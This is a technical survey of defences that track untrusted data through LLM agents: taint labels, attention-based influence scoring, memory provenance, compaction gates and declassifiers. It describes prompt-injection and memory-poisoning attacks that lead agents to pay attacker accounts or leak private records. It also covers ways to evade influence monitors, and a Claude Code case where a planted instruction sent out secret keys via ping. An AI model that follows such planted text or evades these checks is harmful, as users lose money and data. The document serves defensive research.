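1. From each of *n* labelled families, draw one place where the program calls a model, and then one input that reached the output there.
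2. Sort the *n* scores.
3. For a permitted miss rate α, set the threshold at the *k*-th lowest score, where *k* is α(*n* + 1) rounded down.
4. Report every input that scores at or above the threshold, and drop the labels of the rest.

With 999 families and an α of 1%, *k* is 10, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. If a flow from a new family comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000. Its chance of falling below the threshold is therefore at most 10 in 1,000. With fewer than 99 families, *k* is zero and Sightline can't drop any labels at this α (calculated).

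This argument works for any score, but a better score lets the system drop more labels. A random score would also miss about 1% of true flows, but it would remove only about 1% of the spurious ones. At α = 1%, Sightline removed 65.6% of the spurious flows with Qwen3-8B, 58.5% with Granite 4.2 3B, 61.6% with Gemma 4 E2B and 43.9% with Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, which has only four attention layers to measure. When Xu and colleagues calibrated the threshold on the older collection of programs instead, Sightline still removed 43.8–60.1%.

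The 1% is an average over programs and possible calibration sets, so Sightline could miss nothing in most programs and a great deal in a few. A stricter threshold, which keeps the miss rate within 1% for 90% of calibration sets, removed 33.7–58.0% of the spurious flows.

### When the model is certain

Xu and colleagues argue that GIF's signal disappears exactly when a source determines the output. In their two-token example, the next token is either "yes" or "no". The source is a single number *u*, currently equal to 1. The score of "yes" is β*u* and the score of "no" is 0, so

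P("yes") = 1 / (1 + e^(−β*u*)).

A larger β means the source affects the answer more strongly. If *p* is the probability of "yes", the gradient of log *p* is β(1 − *p*), and M is the single number β²*p*(1 − *p*).

| | β = 1 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" at *u* = 1 | 0.73 | 0.999999998 |
| Probability of "yes" at *u* = −1 | 0.27 | 0.000000002 |
| Gradient at *u* = 1 | 0.27 | 0.00000004 |
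| M at *u* = 1 | 0.20 | 0.0000008 |

With β = 20, changing *u* from 1 to −1 turns a practically certain "yes" into a practically certain "no". Yet M is about 240,000 times smaller than with β = 1, because of the factor 1 − *p*. When *p* is close to 1, a tiny change in the source can't noticeably alter the model's probabilities.

The example is consistent with GIF's theorem, which applies only as the noise approaches zero and gives no guarantee at σ² = 1. With β = 20 and that σ², the bound is less than a millionth of a bit. Noise of that size would reverse the answer about 16% of the time, so the true mutual information is more than half a bit (calculated).

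Agents routinely make such decisions. For example, if an agent asks a model whether the supplier's payment terms have changed, the model may answer "yes" with near certainty because of one sentence on the page. In Xu and colleagues' data, Qwen3-8B gave alternative tokens less than 1% of the probability in one output out of five.

The next table gives the range of results across the four models. The last two columns show AUROC when the prompt contained two extra copies of the input, and AUROC for the 20% of outputs the model was most certain about.

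| Method | Macro-F1 | Spurious flows removed at α = 1% | AUROC, extra copies | AUROC, most certain outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 81.1–86.7 | 43.9–65.6% | 0.99–1.00 | 0.91–0.96 |
| Replacing the input | 78.7–80.5 | 15.0–22.2% | 0.88–0.92 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Removing the input | 75.2–78.8 | 13.2–18.9% | 0.54–0.69 | 0.84–0.89 |
| RTBAS, attention | 72.9–74.1 | 14.7–29.4% | 0.84–0.99 | 0.83–0.89 |
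| GIF, 32 output tokens | 59.6–67.8 | 0.6–12.1% | 0.63–0.74 | 0.63–0.75 |

Removing one input at a time, the test that CausalArmor uses, falls close to chance when copies are present.

The threshold worsens the problem with outputs the model is certain about. If more than 1% of true flows score near zero, a threshold that may miss only 1% must also be near zero, and hardly any spurious flows score below it. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, Xu and colleagues let each method miss 5% of the true flows. All of GIF's misses were in the most certain fifth of outputs, and GIF still reported 88.9% of the spurious flows. Sightline reported only 23.6%, but it missed 10.1% of the true flows in the most certain fifth, twice its overall rate, so it has a milder form of the same weakness. Calibrating each fifth separately corrects this but removes slightly fewer spurious flows.

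### Why both teams can be right

Štorek and colleagues tested whether GIF could separate runs with a violation from runs without one, using the benchmarks' own checks as labels. Xu and colleagues instead tested whether a method could determine whether each input had reached the output.

The use of thresholds explains even more. Štorek and colleagues ranked tokens within each tool call. All the tokens in a context share the same F for a given output token, so certainty shrinks their scores together and largely preserves their order. Suppose that, for a confident "yes", the supplier's page scores 0.0000008 and the user's address book 0.00000002. The page still ranks first. Xu and colleagues had to compare scores from different calls against one threshold, and both of these scores would fall below almost any threshold that removes labels elsewhere. Results from the simple gradient support this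 explanation. It ranks tokens about as well as GIF does, even though it has no factor 1 − *p*, because it measures the effect on the output token's score rather than its probability.

GIF is therefore a reasonable tool for choosing which text to show a reviewer, but its raw score is a poor basis for dropping labels. The evidence that Sightline is better at deciding when to drop labels is fairly strong. Xu and colleagues also gave all seven competing methods the same training labels and basic information about each call, and these methods still trailed Sightline by 3.2 to 23.8 points. However, each team reimplemented the rival methods it tested, and the same procedure produced Sightline's training and test labels.

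### Dropping labels in an agent's run

Xu and colleagues also applied Sightline to AgentDojo. They recorded a Qwen3-8B agent under attack and selected 120 steps with tool calls from 106 runs, which gave 517 pairs of an input and a call. They measured how many of the join rule's unnecessary labels each method could remove at a permitted miss rate of 5%, using runs as the units for calibration.

Sightline removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9% of the true flows. AttnTrace, another method based on attention, removed 38.3%, and the other six methods removed at most 15.7%. Xu and colleagues then applied a policy like FIDES's, which blocks any call that has side effects and carries an untrusted label. With Sightline's labels, the policy blocked all 34 attack calls. With GIF's labels, it let through at most one on average, but GIF left most of the unnecessary labels in place.

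With zero out of 34, the true rate could still be as high as 8%. The experiment replayed recorded calls, so it also doesn't show whether the agent would complete more tasks. Halving the number of unnecessary labels may unblock fewer than half of the wrongly blocked calls, because one remaining untrusted label is enough to block a call.

### Closed models and cost

Most commercial models don't expose their attention weights or gradients. All three methods can instead run a small open model, called a surrogate, over the closed model's recorded text. Zhong and colleagues analysed the output of GPT-4o and Claude with a 125-million-parameter surrogate. The surrogate's attention scores were much higher for text that a tool call depended on than for other text, though the separation was weaker for Claude. Štorek and colleagues replaced GPT-OSS-120B with a surrogate 200 times smaller, and the F1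 score of the complete system, including its declassifier, changed by at most 0.7 points.

Xu and colleagues used each of their four models as a surrogate to analyse the output of the other three. Macro-F1 was on average 0.4 points lower than when a model analysed its own output, and the three ordinary transformers analysed Nemotron's output better than Nemotron did. A surrogate can't observe another model's computation, so it must be estimating from the text whether the output depends on the input. That is useful for flows that are visible in the text, but less reassuring for influence that leaves no trace there, such as a page's effect on reasoning that a commercial model keeps hidden. The models standing in for closed ones were also small open models with their reasoning mode switched off.

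| Method | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| RTBAS, attention | 8.7 seconds per AgentDojo banking task, compared with 4.4 without a defence |
| RTBAS, judge | 9.7 seconds per banking task |
| GIF | 7 to 14 times Sightline's time per call |
| Sightline | 0.12–0.20 seconds per call, or about 2% extra if it runs while the model writes |
| One LLM labelling one input | 12.9 seconds and 4 cents |

Sightline uses little enough compute to run on every call, but its training and calibration labels must first be generated with the slow LLM procedure in the last row.

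### When an attacker chooses the data

Sightline's guarantee assumes that future calls resemble the calibration data. More exactly, it assumes that the program families are exchangeable, meaning that the order in which they were drawn makes no difference. This is reasonable for ordinary programs, and the miss rate stayed near 1% on a different collection, but the assumption fails when someone writes a web page so that Sightline will miss it.

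If each wording of a planted instruction has a 1% chance of scoring below the threshold, an attacker who tests 300 independent wordings has a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. The attacker also needs the agent to obey that wording, which may be difficult if obedience requires attention from the same heads. But when the surrogate is a public model, the attacker can run the search on their own computer. Xu and colleagues' agent experiment used AgentDojo's existing attacks for both calibration and testing, so it provides no evidence about attacks written to lower Sightline's score. GIF's theorem doesn't cover such attacks either, because it concerns tiny changes to a fixed prompt and an attacker can write any prompt.

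The damage from an evasion depends on what the system does with a source it has cleared. If it only drops the label, the evasion makes a call look trusted even though the attacker caused it. If it also masks the source and lets the model choose again, as RTBAS does, the attacker's text leaves the context along with its label. Combining Sightline's scores with RTBAS's masking would therefore make evasion much less useful, but the agent would have to generate each affected step twice.

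## Labels across memory, summaries and sessions

Sightline can only measure how much a tool call depends on the supplier's page while the page is in the context. If the agent saves the supplier's new account number in a note and pays an invoice a week later in a new session, the context contains the note but not the page. A context label is also lost unless something carries it from one session to the next.

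### From the supplier's page to the payment

Suppose a planner like FIDES's basic one keeps its labels only in the running program.

| Step | What happens | Does the "untrusted" label survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | The model condenses the page into a short note with the account number | Yes, the join covers everything the model has read |
| Write | The agent calls `save_note`, and the database stores the text | Only until the call ends, because the database has no field for the label |
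| Embedding | The store turns the note into a vector so that a search by meaning can find it | No, the vector represents only the text |
| New session | The program stops and later starts again | No, the new context label is trusted |
| Retrieval | A search for the supplier returns the note | No, the text arrives with whatever label the memory tool has by default |
| Action | The agent calls `pay_invoice` | No, if memory counts as trusted by default |

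The label is lost when an ordinary program copies the text without it. A database that stores a note's text and date can also store its label, and the note's vector doesn't need one because it only helps the search find the record. Denning's example of two processes that share a variable has the same gap, and storing the label with the data fixes it there too. This is therefore an engineering gap, and would be a limit of labels themselves only if untrusted data could become trusted even when every program applied the rules correctly.

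Treating all memory as untrusted by default would stop the false payment, but it would also block actions based on notes the user wrote.

Closing the gap everywhere is harder than adding a field to one database, because an agent with file tools can save text in many places. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a project's instruction file in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent can edit this file, and the next session loads it as part of a user message.

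### How often a stored text takes effect

An attacker's text can persist in an agent's state across sessions. Fei and colleagues cite *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a systematic study of memory poisoning, as one example of work on this problem. Ouyang and Hou measured how often such text leads to an action. In their two-session test, the agent first summarised an untrusted vendor document into memory and later retrieved only the summary. Without a defence, gpt-5.3-codex made the unwanted tool call in 5 of 20 trials, gpt-5.4-mini made it in 2 of 10, and gpt-5.2 never made it.

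The later task also affects whether an agent follows a stored instruction. When the user's request was unrelated to the instruction, gpt-5.3-codex never followed it, even without a defence. The researchers planted the text used in these tests, so the results don't show how common poisoned memories are in deployed agents.

### NeuroTaint: saving the label with the note

NeuroTaint closes the gap in the most direct way:

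1. When the agent writes to memory, NeuroTaint saves the content's labels in a metadata field next to the text.
2. At the end of the session, it saves its list of labels and its provenance graph to disk.
3. The next session loads both.
4. When the agent retrieves the note, NeuroTaint reads the metadata and connects the note to the original page.
5. When the agent makes the payment, NeuroTaint tests whether the page influenced it.

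The restored label only makes the page a candidate for NeuroTaint's usual tests, which should detect the copied account number.

Cai and colleagues illustrate NeuroTaint with an agent that uses Mem0, a memory system. The agent stores a confidential revenue forecast on the first day and uses it in an internal operations report on the fourth. NeuroTaint traces the report back to the stored forecast. The user asked for the report and the example includes no unauthorised reader, so it demonstrates tracking a flow rather than stopping an attack. On TaintBench, NeuroTaint detected 28 of the 30 flows across sessions or agents.

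In NeuroTaint's threat model, Cai and colleagues assume an attacker who can publish web pages, send emails or insert entries into shared databases, but can't access the agent's system prompt, model weights or execution environment. Ouyang and Hou object that NeuroTaint doesn't protect its labels cryptographically, so anyone who can write to the memory store undetected can change them. If several people or agents share that store, this attack may fall within NeuroTaint's threat model.

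### MemLineage: signing the note and its ancestry

MemLineage assumes an attacker who knows its whole design and controls at least one source that the agent reads. The attacker can put text into memory only through the agent's normal operations, and can't read the signing keys or change the program.

A digital signature shows who wrote an entry and whether anyone has changed it since. That isn't enough for the supplier's account number, because the agent really did write the note. MemLineage therefore signs the note's ancestry as well:

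1. When the agent writes a note, MemLineage lists the entries that may have contributed to it, called its parents, and gives each a weight from 0 to 1.
2. It calculates the note's trust level from the parents.
3. It signs the text, trust level, parents and weights together, and adds a fingerprint of the entry to a log that reveals later changes.
4. On retrieval, it discards any entry that fails the signature or log check, and attaches the trust level to the rest.
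5. Before a sensitive tool call, it checks the trust levels of the memory entries that the call's parameters mention. It can then block the call, ask the user, or replace an untrusted parameter with a trusted value.

The levels run from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), with 1 and 2 for notes derived from trusted and untrusted entries. For a note *c* with parents *p*, the level is

level(*c*) = the maximum of level(*p*) over all parents with weight *w*(*p*, *c*) > τ.

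If every parent has weight 1, this rule is the ordinary join. If an LLM judge sets the weights, the rule becomes a form of semantic tracking, because the label spreads only where the judge finds enough influence. Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label survives a chain of any length if every weight along the chain exceeds τ. At each step, the maximum includes the previous note's level, so the level can't drop below 2.

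A judge may not meet this condition. In one schedule, the judge's weights fall from 0.90 to 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22 over five rewritings. With τ = 0.3, the label remains through the first four and is lost at the fifth. MemLineage then marks the note as fully trusted, because no parent's weight is above the threshold. An attacker who got the judge to score every parent low would achieve the same result. The stricter alternative refuses sensitive actions based on notes without a recorded parent, but this also blocks a reminder that the user saved directly.

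The default list of parents can also be incomplete. MemLineage takes it from the most recent retrieval, so it could omit an entry that the agent retrieved earlier and still has in its context. A context label would cover that entry.

In a scripted test with three kinds of memory attack, all three succeeded without a defence, signatures alone stopped one, and MemLineage stopped all three. The script fixed the agent's behaviour in advance, so the test confirms that the rules work as designed but doesn't estimate a real success rate. In the live two-session test, MemLineage allowed no unwanted calls in 20 trials with gpt-5.3-codex and 10 with gpt-5.4-mini. With so few trials, the true rates of unwanted calls could be as high as 16% and 28%.

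In the six AgentDojo cases with a deliberately vulnerable agent, the agent completed two of the user's tasks when MemLineage only blocked the attacker's calls. It completed four when MemLineage could replace the attacker's recipient and amount with values from a trusted bill. Those values came from the benchmark's own answers. A real system would need an authenticated source for them, such as the bank's invoice records.

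Writing an entry takes about 0.2 milliseconds and checking one takes 0.1. A judge adds one LLM call per write.

### SPA: planning without reading the note

Girrens and Wang allow for an attacker who controls entire third-party tools, including their descriptions and results, as well as web pages and emails. They trust the user's request and the operator's security policies. Their system, SPA, would handle the supplier's account number like this:

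1. Before any tool runs, a planning model writes a complete plan to read the page, extract the account number with a quarantined model, and keep the result. It adds a description of each result, such as "the supplier's bank account number".
2. SPA runs the plan and stores the number, its label and the description separately.
3. A week later, the planning model sees the user's new request and the description, but not the number. It plans to retrieve the number and pay the invoice.
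4. SPA checks this plan before running it. The retrieval step restores the untrusted label.
5. If the payment tool requires trusted input, SPA rejects the whole plan. The planning model doesn't get a second attempt.

The page can't influence the description, because the planning model wrote it before anyone opened the page. SPA also checks both branches of every condition, and a branch can't set a variable that later steps use. SPA's planning language therefore can't express Fenton's program, which leaks a secret through a branch that does not run.

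To test reuse across requests, Girrens and Wang split AgentDojo's 97 tasks into conversations of two to five requests. The agents used gpt-5.4-nano.

| Stored values | Label checks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible to the planner | Off | 65.9% | 66.8% | 0.6% |
| Hidden | Off | 62.5% | 60.0% | 0.3% |
| Hidden | On | 35.3% | 33.7% | 0.2% |

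Hiding the values reduced performance only slightly. When an earlier request had stored the needed result, the later plan retrieved it in 95.4% of cases without label checks and 89.9% with them. As in the single-request tests, the label checks reduced performance far more, because they rejected about 45% of the runs.

The table is much weaker evidence about protection, because only 0.6% of attacks succeeded even with all stored values visible and no checks. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attack they used is a weak test of delayed memory poisoning. The remaining 0.2% also overstates the risk, since it includes two runs that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks although SPA had rejected the plan.

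### When a summary takes the user's place

A label can also go wrong within a single session. When a conversation approaches the model's context limit, the controlling program has a model summarise the earlier messages and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. A context label should be easy to carry over, because the summary gets the label the context already had. But labels on individual values lose precision, because a summary that mixes trusted and untrusted values becomes untrusted as a whole.

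Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions, 100 in Claude Code and 1,008 in OpenAI's Codex. In every case, the program inserted the summary as a message from the user. Message roles such as "user" and "tool" act as simple integrity labels, so this amounts to endorsing everything in the summary, including text from web pages, without anyone's approval.

The error matters for systems such as Progent, which derives a policy, a list of permitted tool calls, from the latest user message. Progent normally does this once per session. Fei and colleagues had it derive a new policy for each request, because the agent completed the second task in 7 of 60 sessions with a fixed policy, compared with 41 when the policy could change. After compaction, Progent reads the summary as if the user had written it.

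In the clearest test, the user gives the agent the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says. The attacker wrote the notice, which lists a different account as plain data. After compaction, the user asks the agent to pay the rent. When Progent read only the user's words, its policy never allowed a payment to the attacker's account. When Progent read the summary, the policy allowed that payment in 290 of 320 cases (91%) with GPT-4o writing the policy and in 59% with GPT-5.5. An agent running on gpt-5.4-mini completed the payment to the attacker in 33 of 80 reruns.

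Better summaries solve only part of the problem. Of 1,472 summaries from other tests, 918 left out the attacker's account number, email address or web address, and none of the policies based on those 918 included it. But a policy can also allow any recipient, and for this reason 78 of 410 banking policies based on summaries without the attacker's account would still have allowed the transfer.

Warnings in the summary helped. When summaries kept the attacker's identifier, Progent's policy named it in 7 of 230 cases where the summary included a word such as "suspicious" or "untrusted", and in 349 of 536 cases where it didn't. Newer models flagged nearly every planted instruction but seldom flagged an account number presented as ordinary data.

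Fei and colleagues prove that no method that reads only the text can fully solve this. Let *p*_L be the probability that a system permits an action using a value from a legitimate record, and *p*_A the probability for a forged one. P_L and P_A are the probability distributions of the whole text in the two cases. Then

*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of texts. The system's decision depends only on the text, so the rates at which it accepts legitimate and forged records can differ by at most this distance. If the distance is 0.1 and the system accepts 95% of legitimate records, it must accept at least 85% of forged ones. If the two distributions are identical, the distance is 0 and the system accepts both kinds of record equally often.

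This is a strong argument for labels, because a label can preserve information about the author that the text doesn't contain. But the label has to distinguish the relevant sources. If the user asks the agent to take the account number from a notice, a label that only marks which words came from the user can't separate the genuine notice from the forged one, since neither came from the user.

The proposed repair gives the agent and the authorisation system different texts:

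1. The program adds a cryptographic code to each user message when it arrives.
2. At compaction, it copies all user messages word for word and seals the complete list in order.
3. Before deriving a policy, a gate checks the codes, the order and the number of messages.
4. Progent reads only the user's messages, while the agent reads the summary. If a check fails, the policy permits nothing.

The attacker in this threat model can plant data and tamper with files that the program later reads back, but can't change the program or obtain its keys. In 40 attacked AgentDojo runs without the gate, seven attacks succeeded after compaction and the agent completed nine user tasks. With the gate and the same summary, no attacks succeeded and the agent completed 13 tasks. It completed 19 when the program also inserted the summary as a tool result, compared with 27 without compaction. The gate is less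 effective if the user's request doesn't specify the recipient, and one attack succeeded in a variant where the agent read only the user's messages.

OpenAI made a simpler change to Codex's reviewer in October 2026 so that it attributes summaries to the assistant. Fei and colleagues built a filter on the same principle, and in all 40 runs it gave Progent the same text as the gate did. But when the messages passed through a file that the agent could edit, the filter accepted old messages that an attacker had replayed, while the gate rejected them.

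### How a whole store becomes untrusted

Saving every label correctly creates the opposite problem. Suppose 5% of the notes in a large store are untrusted. From time to time the agent reorganises the store, writing each new note from five old ones picked at random, in a separate model call. Under the join rule, a new note is trusted only if all five old notes are. If *u* is the untrusted share at the start, the trusted share after *n* rounds is

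(1 − *u*)^(5*ⁿ*).

| Rounds of rewriting | Trusted share, starting at 95% | Trusted share, starting at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 95% |
| 2 | 28% | 78% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 28% |
| 4 | practically 0% | 0.2% |

If the agent reorganises the store once per session, almost all of it becomes untrusted within three or four sessions. Rewriting all the notes in a single context would be worse, because one untrusted note would taint everything the agent wrote after reading it.

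Real stores may deteriorate more slowly. Searches return notes on related subjects, so a note about the supplier may never mix with notes about the user's holidays. An agent that only adds notes also leaves the old labels unchanged. But a session that retrieves ten random notes from the original store still has a 40% chance of getting at least one untrusted note, and everything it saves afterwards is untrusted too.

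Ouyang and Hou tested the effect on 13 scripted actions whose context contained both trusted and untrusted information. A rule that blocked sensitive actions whenever the context was untrusted allowed none of the 13. Checking the source of each parameter separately allowed nine, some after replacing an attacker's value with a trusted one. It still blocked the attacker's value in every case. A judge that propagates fewer labels would also slow the spread, but it can lose a label that matters, as in the chain of five rewritings.

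### Expiry, endorsement and separate stores

Expiry can mean deleting an untrusted note after a fixed time or only removing its label. Removing the label is unsafe, because a false account number is still false after 30 days and an attacker can wait for the label to expire. Deleting the note is safer, but the agent loses information that it may need for the next quarterly invoice. Deletion also has little effect if the agent has already copied the number into a newer note. The newer note must keep its own untrusted label after the original is deleted. MemLineage makes this possible by storing a signed trust level with every entry.

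With endorsement, the user confirms the account number and the agent may treat it as trusted from then on. The endorsement is best limited to this number and to payments to this supplier, since the rest of the note may contain other false information. Girrens and Wang suggest a similar approach for SPA, with endorsement for a limited purpose after an explicit check. Confirming the number takes time and protects the user only if they compare it with something the attacker doesn't control, for example by phoning the supplier. A user who sees only the number in the agent's note can't tell whether it is correct.

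The agent can also keep two stores, a trusted one for notes that the user wrote or approved and an untrusted one for everything else. If it searches only the trusted store by default, it can book a meeting room according to the user's saved preferences without reading the supplier's page or anything derived from it. But any note that combines information from both stores must go into the untrusted one. The trusted store therefore grows only when the user adds or approves something, and the agent can't freely use much of what it has learned on its own.

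In Ouyang and Hou's scripted tests, withholding all memory stopped all three attacks but also prevented all four legitimate tasks. SPA is less drastic because it hides stored values from the planning model but still lets a plan use them.

Separate stores also need separate write permissions. If the agent can write to the trusted store, a planted instruction may make it save the false account number there. Fei and colleagues note that their gate needs no cryptographic codes if the program keeps the user's messages in a store that the agent can't write to.

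## Whether research and products are moving to semantic tracking

Research on semantic tracking has grown quickly since 2024, but work on fixed labels has also grown, and several recent systems combine the two. In products, the clearest documented step is towards fixed labels. Microsoft added FIDES, which uses them, to its Agent Framework in May 2026.

Researchers use estimates of influence for three main purposes, and a missed influence has a different consequence in each.

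| Purpose of the estimate | Examples | If it misses an influence |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing a finished run | NeuroTaint | The audit omits the flow, and the action has already happened |
| Removing labels before a fixed check | Permissive label propagation, RTBAS, AgentArmor, Sightline | The check may pass a call it should block, unless the system also removes the source |
| Deciding about the call | AttriGuard, CausalArmor, AgentWatcher | The call goes ahead |

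The dates don't suggest that one approach is replacing the other. Permissive label propagation appeared in 2024 and RTBAS in 2025, before TaintBench reported its low score for FIDES. Six of the nine people who developed FIDES went on to work on Prudentia (2026), which makes labels less obstructive through better planning and endorsement and does not add an estimate of influence. Among the semantic trackers, NeuroTaint's developers present it as a complement to FIDES, and Sightline's developers tested it with a policy like the one in FIDES.

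### FlowSeal: a model that checks what leaves

A model can also act as a declassifier, deciding whether data may leave despite its label. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, use one to protect private records held by a personal assistant. The attacker is an outsider who may write to the assistant and tries to get it to reveal those records. Earlier defences told the assistant's own model to recognise requests for private data and ask for consent. When Shim and colleagues disguised such requests as routine office work, the assistant revealed 43.8–75.6% of the sensitive items despite a carefully written defence prompt, whereas older attacks had obtained 1.9–3.0%. In one of the new attacks, the assistant writes nothing secret but reveals which facts are true by leaving them unchanged, much as Denning's branch leaks information by not running.

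Their system, FlowSeal, combines fixed labels with a separate model:

1. Each private record carries a label with its owner, taken from data such as email senders and document permissions.
2. Ordinary code raises the context label when the assistant reads a record, and gives any derived text the join of its sources' labels.
3. The code intercepts every call that writes or shares something. It lets calls to trusted recipients through and blocks those to blacklisted ones.
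4. For any other recipient, a separate model compares the outgoing text with the private records and answers "safe" or "blocked".

If ℓ is the label, content *c* may go to destination *d* only if

ℓ(*c*) ⊑ ℓ(*d*) or declassify(*c*, *d*) = SAFE.

Across eight attacks, FlowSeal limited leakage to between 0% and 3.3%. The assistant completed 72.4% of harmless tasks with FlowSeal, compared with 75.9% with the best prompt-based defence.

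Under FlowSeal's theorem, private content can't reach an unauthorised recipient unless the separate model makes a mistake. Once the assistant has read a private record, that model decides about every message to an unknown recipient. The fixed code therefore guarantees that the check happens, but not that its result is right. Hiding the conversation from the checking model is sensible because it removes the attacker's arguments. But the attacker can still influence the text that the assistant proposes to send, and Shim and colleagues left prompt injection out of their threat model.

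They also write that FIDES leaves all policy enforcement to the LLM. This is incorrect, since ordinary code checks the labels and the LLM only chooses which calls to propose and which variables to inspect.

### Language-Based Agent Control: a type for trusted data

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) keeps the enforcement fixed and refines what the labels apply to. Its agent acts by writing small programs in Haskell, a language in which a program's type specifies what effects it may have. A type checker examines each program before it runs and sends it back to the model if it doesn't fit the required type.

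For the supplier's invoice, a developer could provide two operations:

```
lookupAccount :: Supplier -> PayIO (Trusted Account)
payInvoice    :: Trusted Account -> Amount -> PayIO ()
```

`PayIO` limits the agent to the operations in the payment library. Only `lookupAccount`, which reads the company's verified register of suppliers, can produce a `Trusted Account`. A program that passes the account number from the supplier's page to `payInvoice` has the wrong type, so it never runs. The agent can still sort, filter and compare data freely, because these computations have no outside effect.

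Zhou and colleagues track information flow with LIO, an existing Haskell library that keeps a context label while a program runs and stops any call that would break the policy. A program can also start a second agent to read the page and receive the result in sealed form, so the program's own label doesn't change. This second agent may use any tool that its label permits, whereas CaMeL's quarantined model may not use tools. Each program can read a result and then ask the model for the next program, so the main agent doesn't have to plan everything in advance.

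Zhou and colleagues compared their implementation, ELBA, with CaMeL on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. ELBA completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with policies on, and about 15% more with policies off. But the four models resisted all 105 attacks in both systems even without policies, so the attacks did not test the protection. The researchers therefore simulated the worst case by making any agent that read a planted instruction carry it out. Each model went through 735 attacked runs.

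| Model | Attacks stopped, no policy | Attacks stopped, policy | Tasks completed, no policy | Tasks completed, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 425 | 735 | 523 | 351 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT-5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

This test is more informative than an ordinary benchmark run because the result doesn't depend on whether the model refuses. It shows that ELBA enforces its policy even when the model obeys the attacker, but not that the policy forbids everything harmful. The policy also reduced the number of completed tasks by 33–44% (calculated). As soon as an agent reads untrusted data, the policy lowers the agent's privileges to those of the data's source. This is a context label with the usual over-tainting, although confined to one agent at a time.

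### Separate authority for each argument

A policy can be more precise if it checks each argument of a call separately. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) credits a system called PACT with showing that this permits more useful calls while still keeping untrusted content out of the arguments that carry authority. The paper also cites ARGUS, which audits an agent's decisions by tracing what influenced them.

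His own system, CXI, requires permission for each protected argument, the exact effect of the call, and the decision to make the call before it runs. These permissions all refer to a fingerprint of one specific action. If the action changes after approval, the fingerprint changes and the call fails.

The misdirected email shows why the arguments are difficult. Its address was trusted, but the page led the agent to choose it. CXI counts an argument as untrusted if untrusted text influenced the choice, even if every character of the value is trusted. It tries to prevent this influence rather than estimate it. With an open model, the strictest version generates the recipient in a fresh prompt that contains only trusted text and values that ordinary code has validated for this argument. A faster version keeps the original context but blocks attention from the recipient's tokens to the page's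 tokens, which removes the direct edges from the propagation graph. It can also block attention to words that the model wrote after reading the page, which cuts the indirect routes. Commercial models don't give access to their attention, so with them CXI can only control and record which texts the model receives for each argument.

In 400 runs with coding agents, no unauthorised argument, effect or call got through, and the agents completed 231 tasks safely. Of the other runs, 73 produced output that CXI couldn't parse, 61 had no authorisation for their effect, and 35 ran with authorisation but failed the task. CXI rejects anything without permission, so the absence of unauthorised calls mainly confirms that the software works as designed. Its protection depends on correct policies and on the code that validates values. If that code accepts the false account number from the supplier's page,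 CXI will let the payment through.

Databases offer an even more exact form of provenance, because a database can determine which stored rows contributed to each row of a result. Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025) use this in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* to enforce a policy against prompt injection, which drops every result row that depends on an unsanitised row. Their system rewrites the agent's query to include the policy check, which adds almost no overhead for most of the queries they tested. This is early work, and the exact tracking ends when the result enters a prompt.

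### The case for graded labels

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* defends fixed enforcement but also recommends research on softer labels, because a label that ends up on everything is useless. It suggests three directions:

- A label could say how much information an output carries about each source.
- A system could remove or change inputs and measure how the agent's actions change.
- Researchers could analyse the model's internals to obtain an ordinary algorithm that behaves like the model, and then track information through that algorithm.

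GIF follows the first direction and CausalArmor the second. The third is still missing. Sightline reads the model's attention, but it doesn't produce an algorithm that a checker could follow step by step.

Graded labels would leave two other problems unsolved. Someone still has to authorise exceptions securely, for example when an agent should follow instructions in a software manual. A system must also decide which pieces of text get their own label. Tokens are too small to have a clear origin, so the paper suggests using existing boundaries such as messages or, for a web agent, the site each text came from.

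The recommendation is also in tension with the paper's objection to learned monitors. The paper argues that an LLM shouldn't enforce a policy, because nobody can specify precisely which actions it will allow, and an attacker can search for inputs that exploit gaps in its reasoning. Attacks optimised separately against a model and its guard can also defeat both together. But if a graded label decides whether a call may run, a learned estimate becomes one of the components that the paper says must work correctly. Sightline's bound on missed flows comes closest to a precise specification, but it doesn't cover hostile text.

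### What the companies document

Microsoft's FIDES is the only one of these label systems documented as part of a product. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) warns that the deployed version treats a source as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites it in October 2026, describes a model that assesses proposed actions, together with permission rules and an optional sandbox. This combines a learned monitor with fixed rules, but as described, the monitor assesses the action itself, not the text that influenced it. The fixed rules have also failed in ways that did not require misleading the monitor. In one case, Claude Code let the network command `ping` run without approval and followed a planted instruction to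 send out secret keys with it. According to a bug report that Zhou and colleagues cite, in March 2026 the rules checked only the first of several commands joined together.

In December 2025, Google described Agent Origin Sets, a fixed restriction for Chrome that limits which websites a browsing agent may read or change. Like labels, the sets use the origin of content, but they only control access and don't track what happens to the text inside the model.

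In October 2026, OpenAI corrected a simple integrity label by changing how Codex attributes summaries. Its other published results emphasise training. Shim and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against prompt injections one-sixth as often as a production model from four months earlier. OpenAI has also said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

None of these descriptions mentions estimating which source influenced a call. Some products could still do this, because companies don't have to publish how their monitors work.

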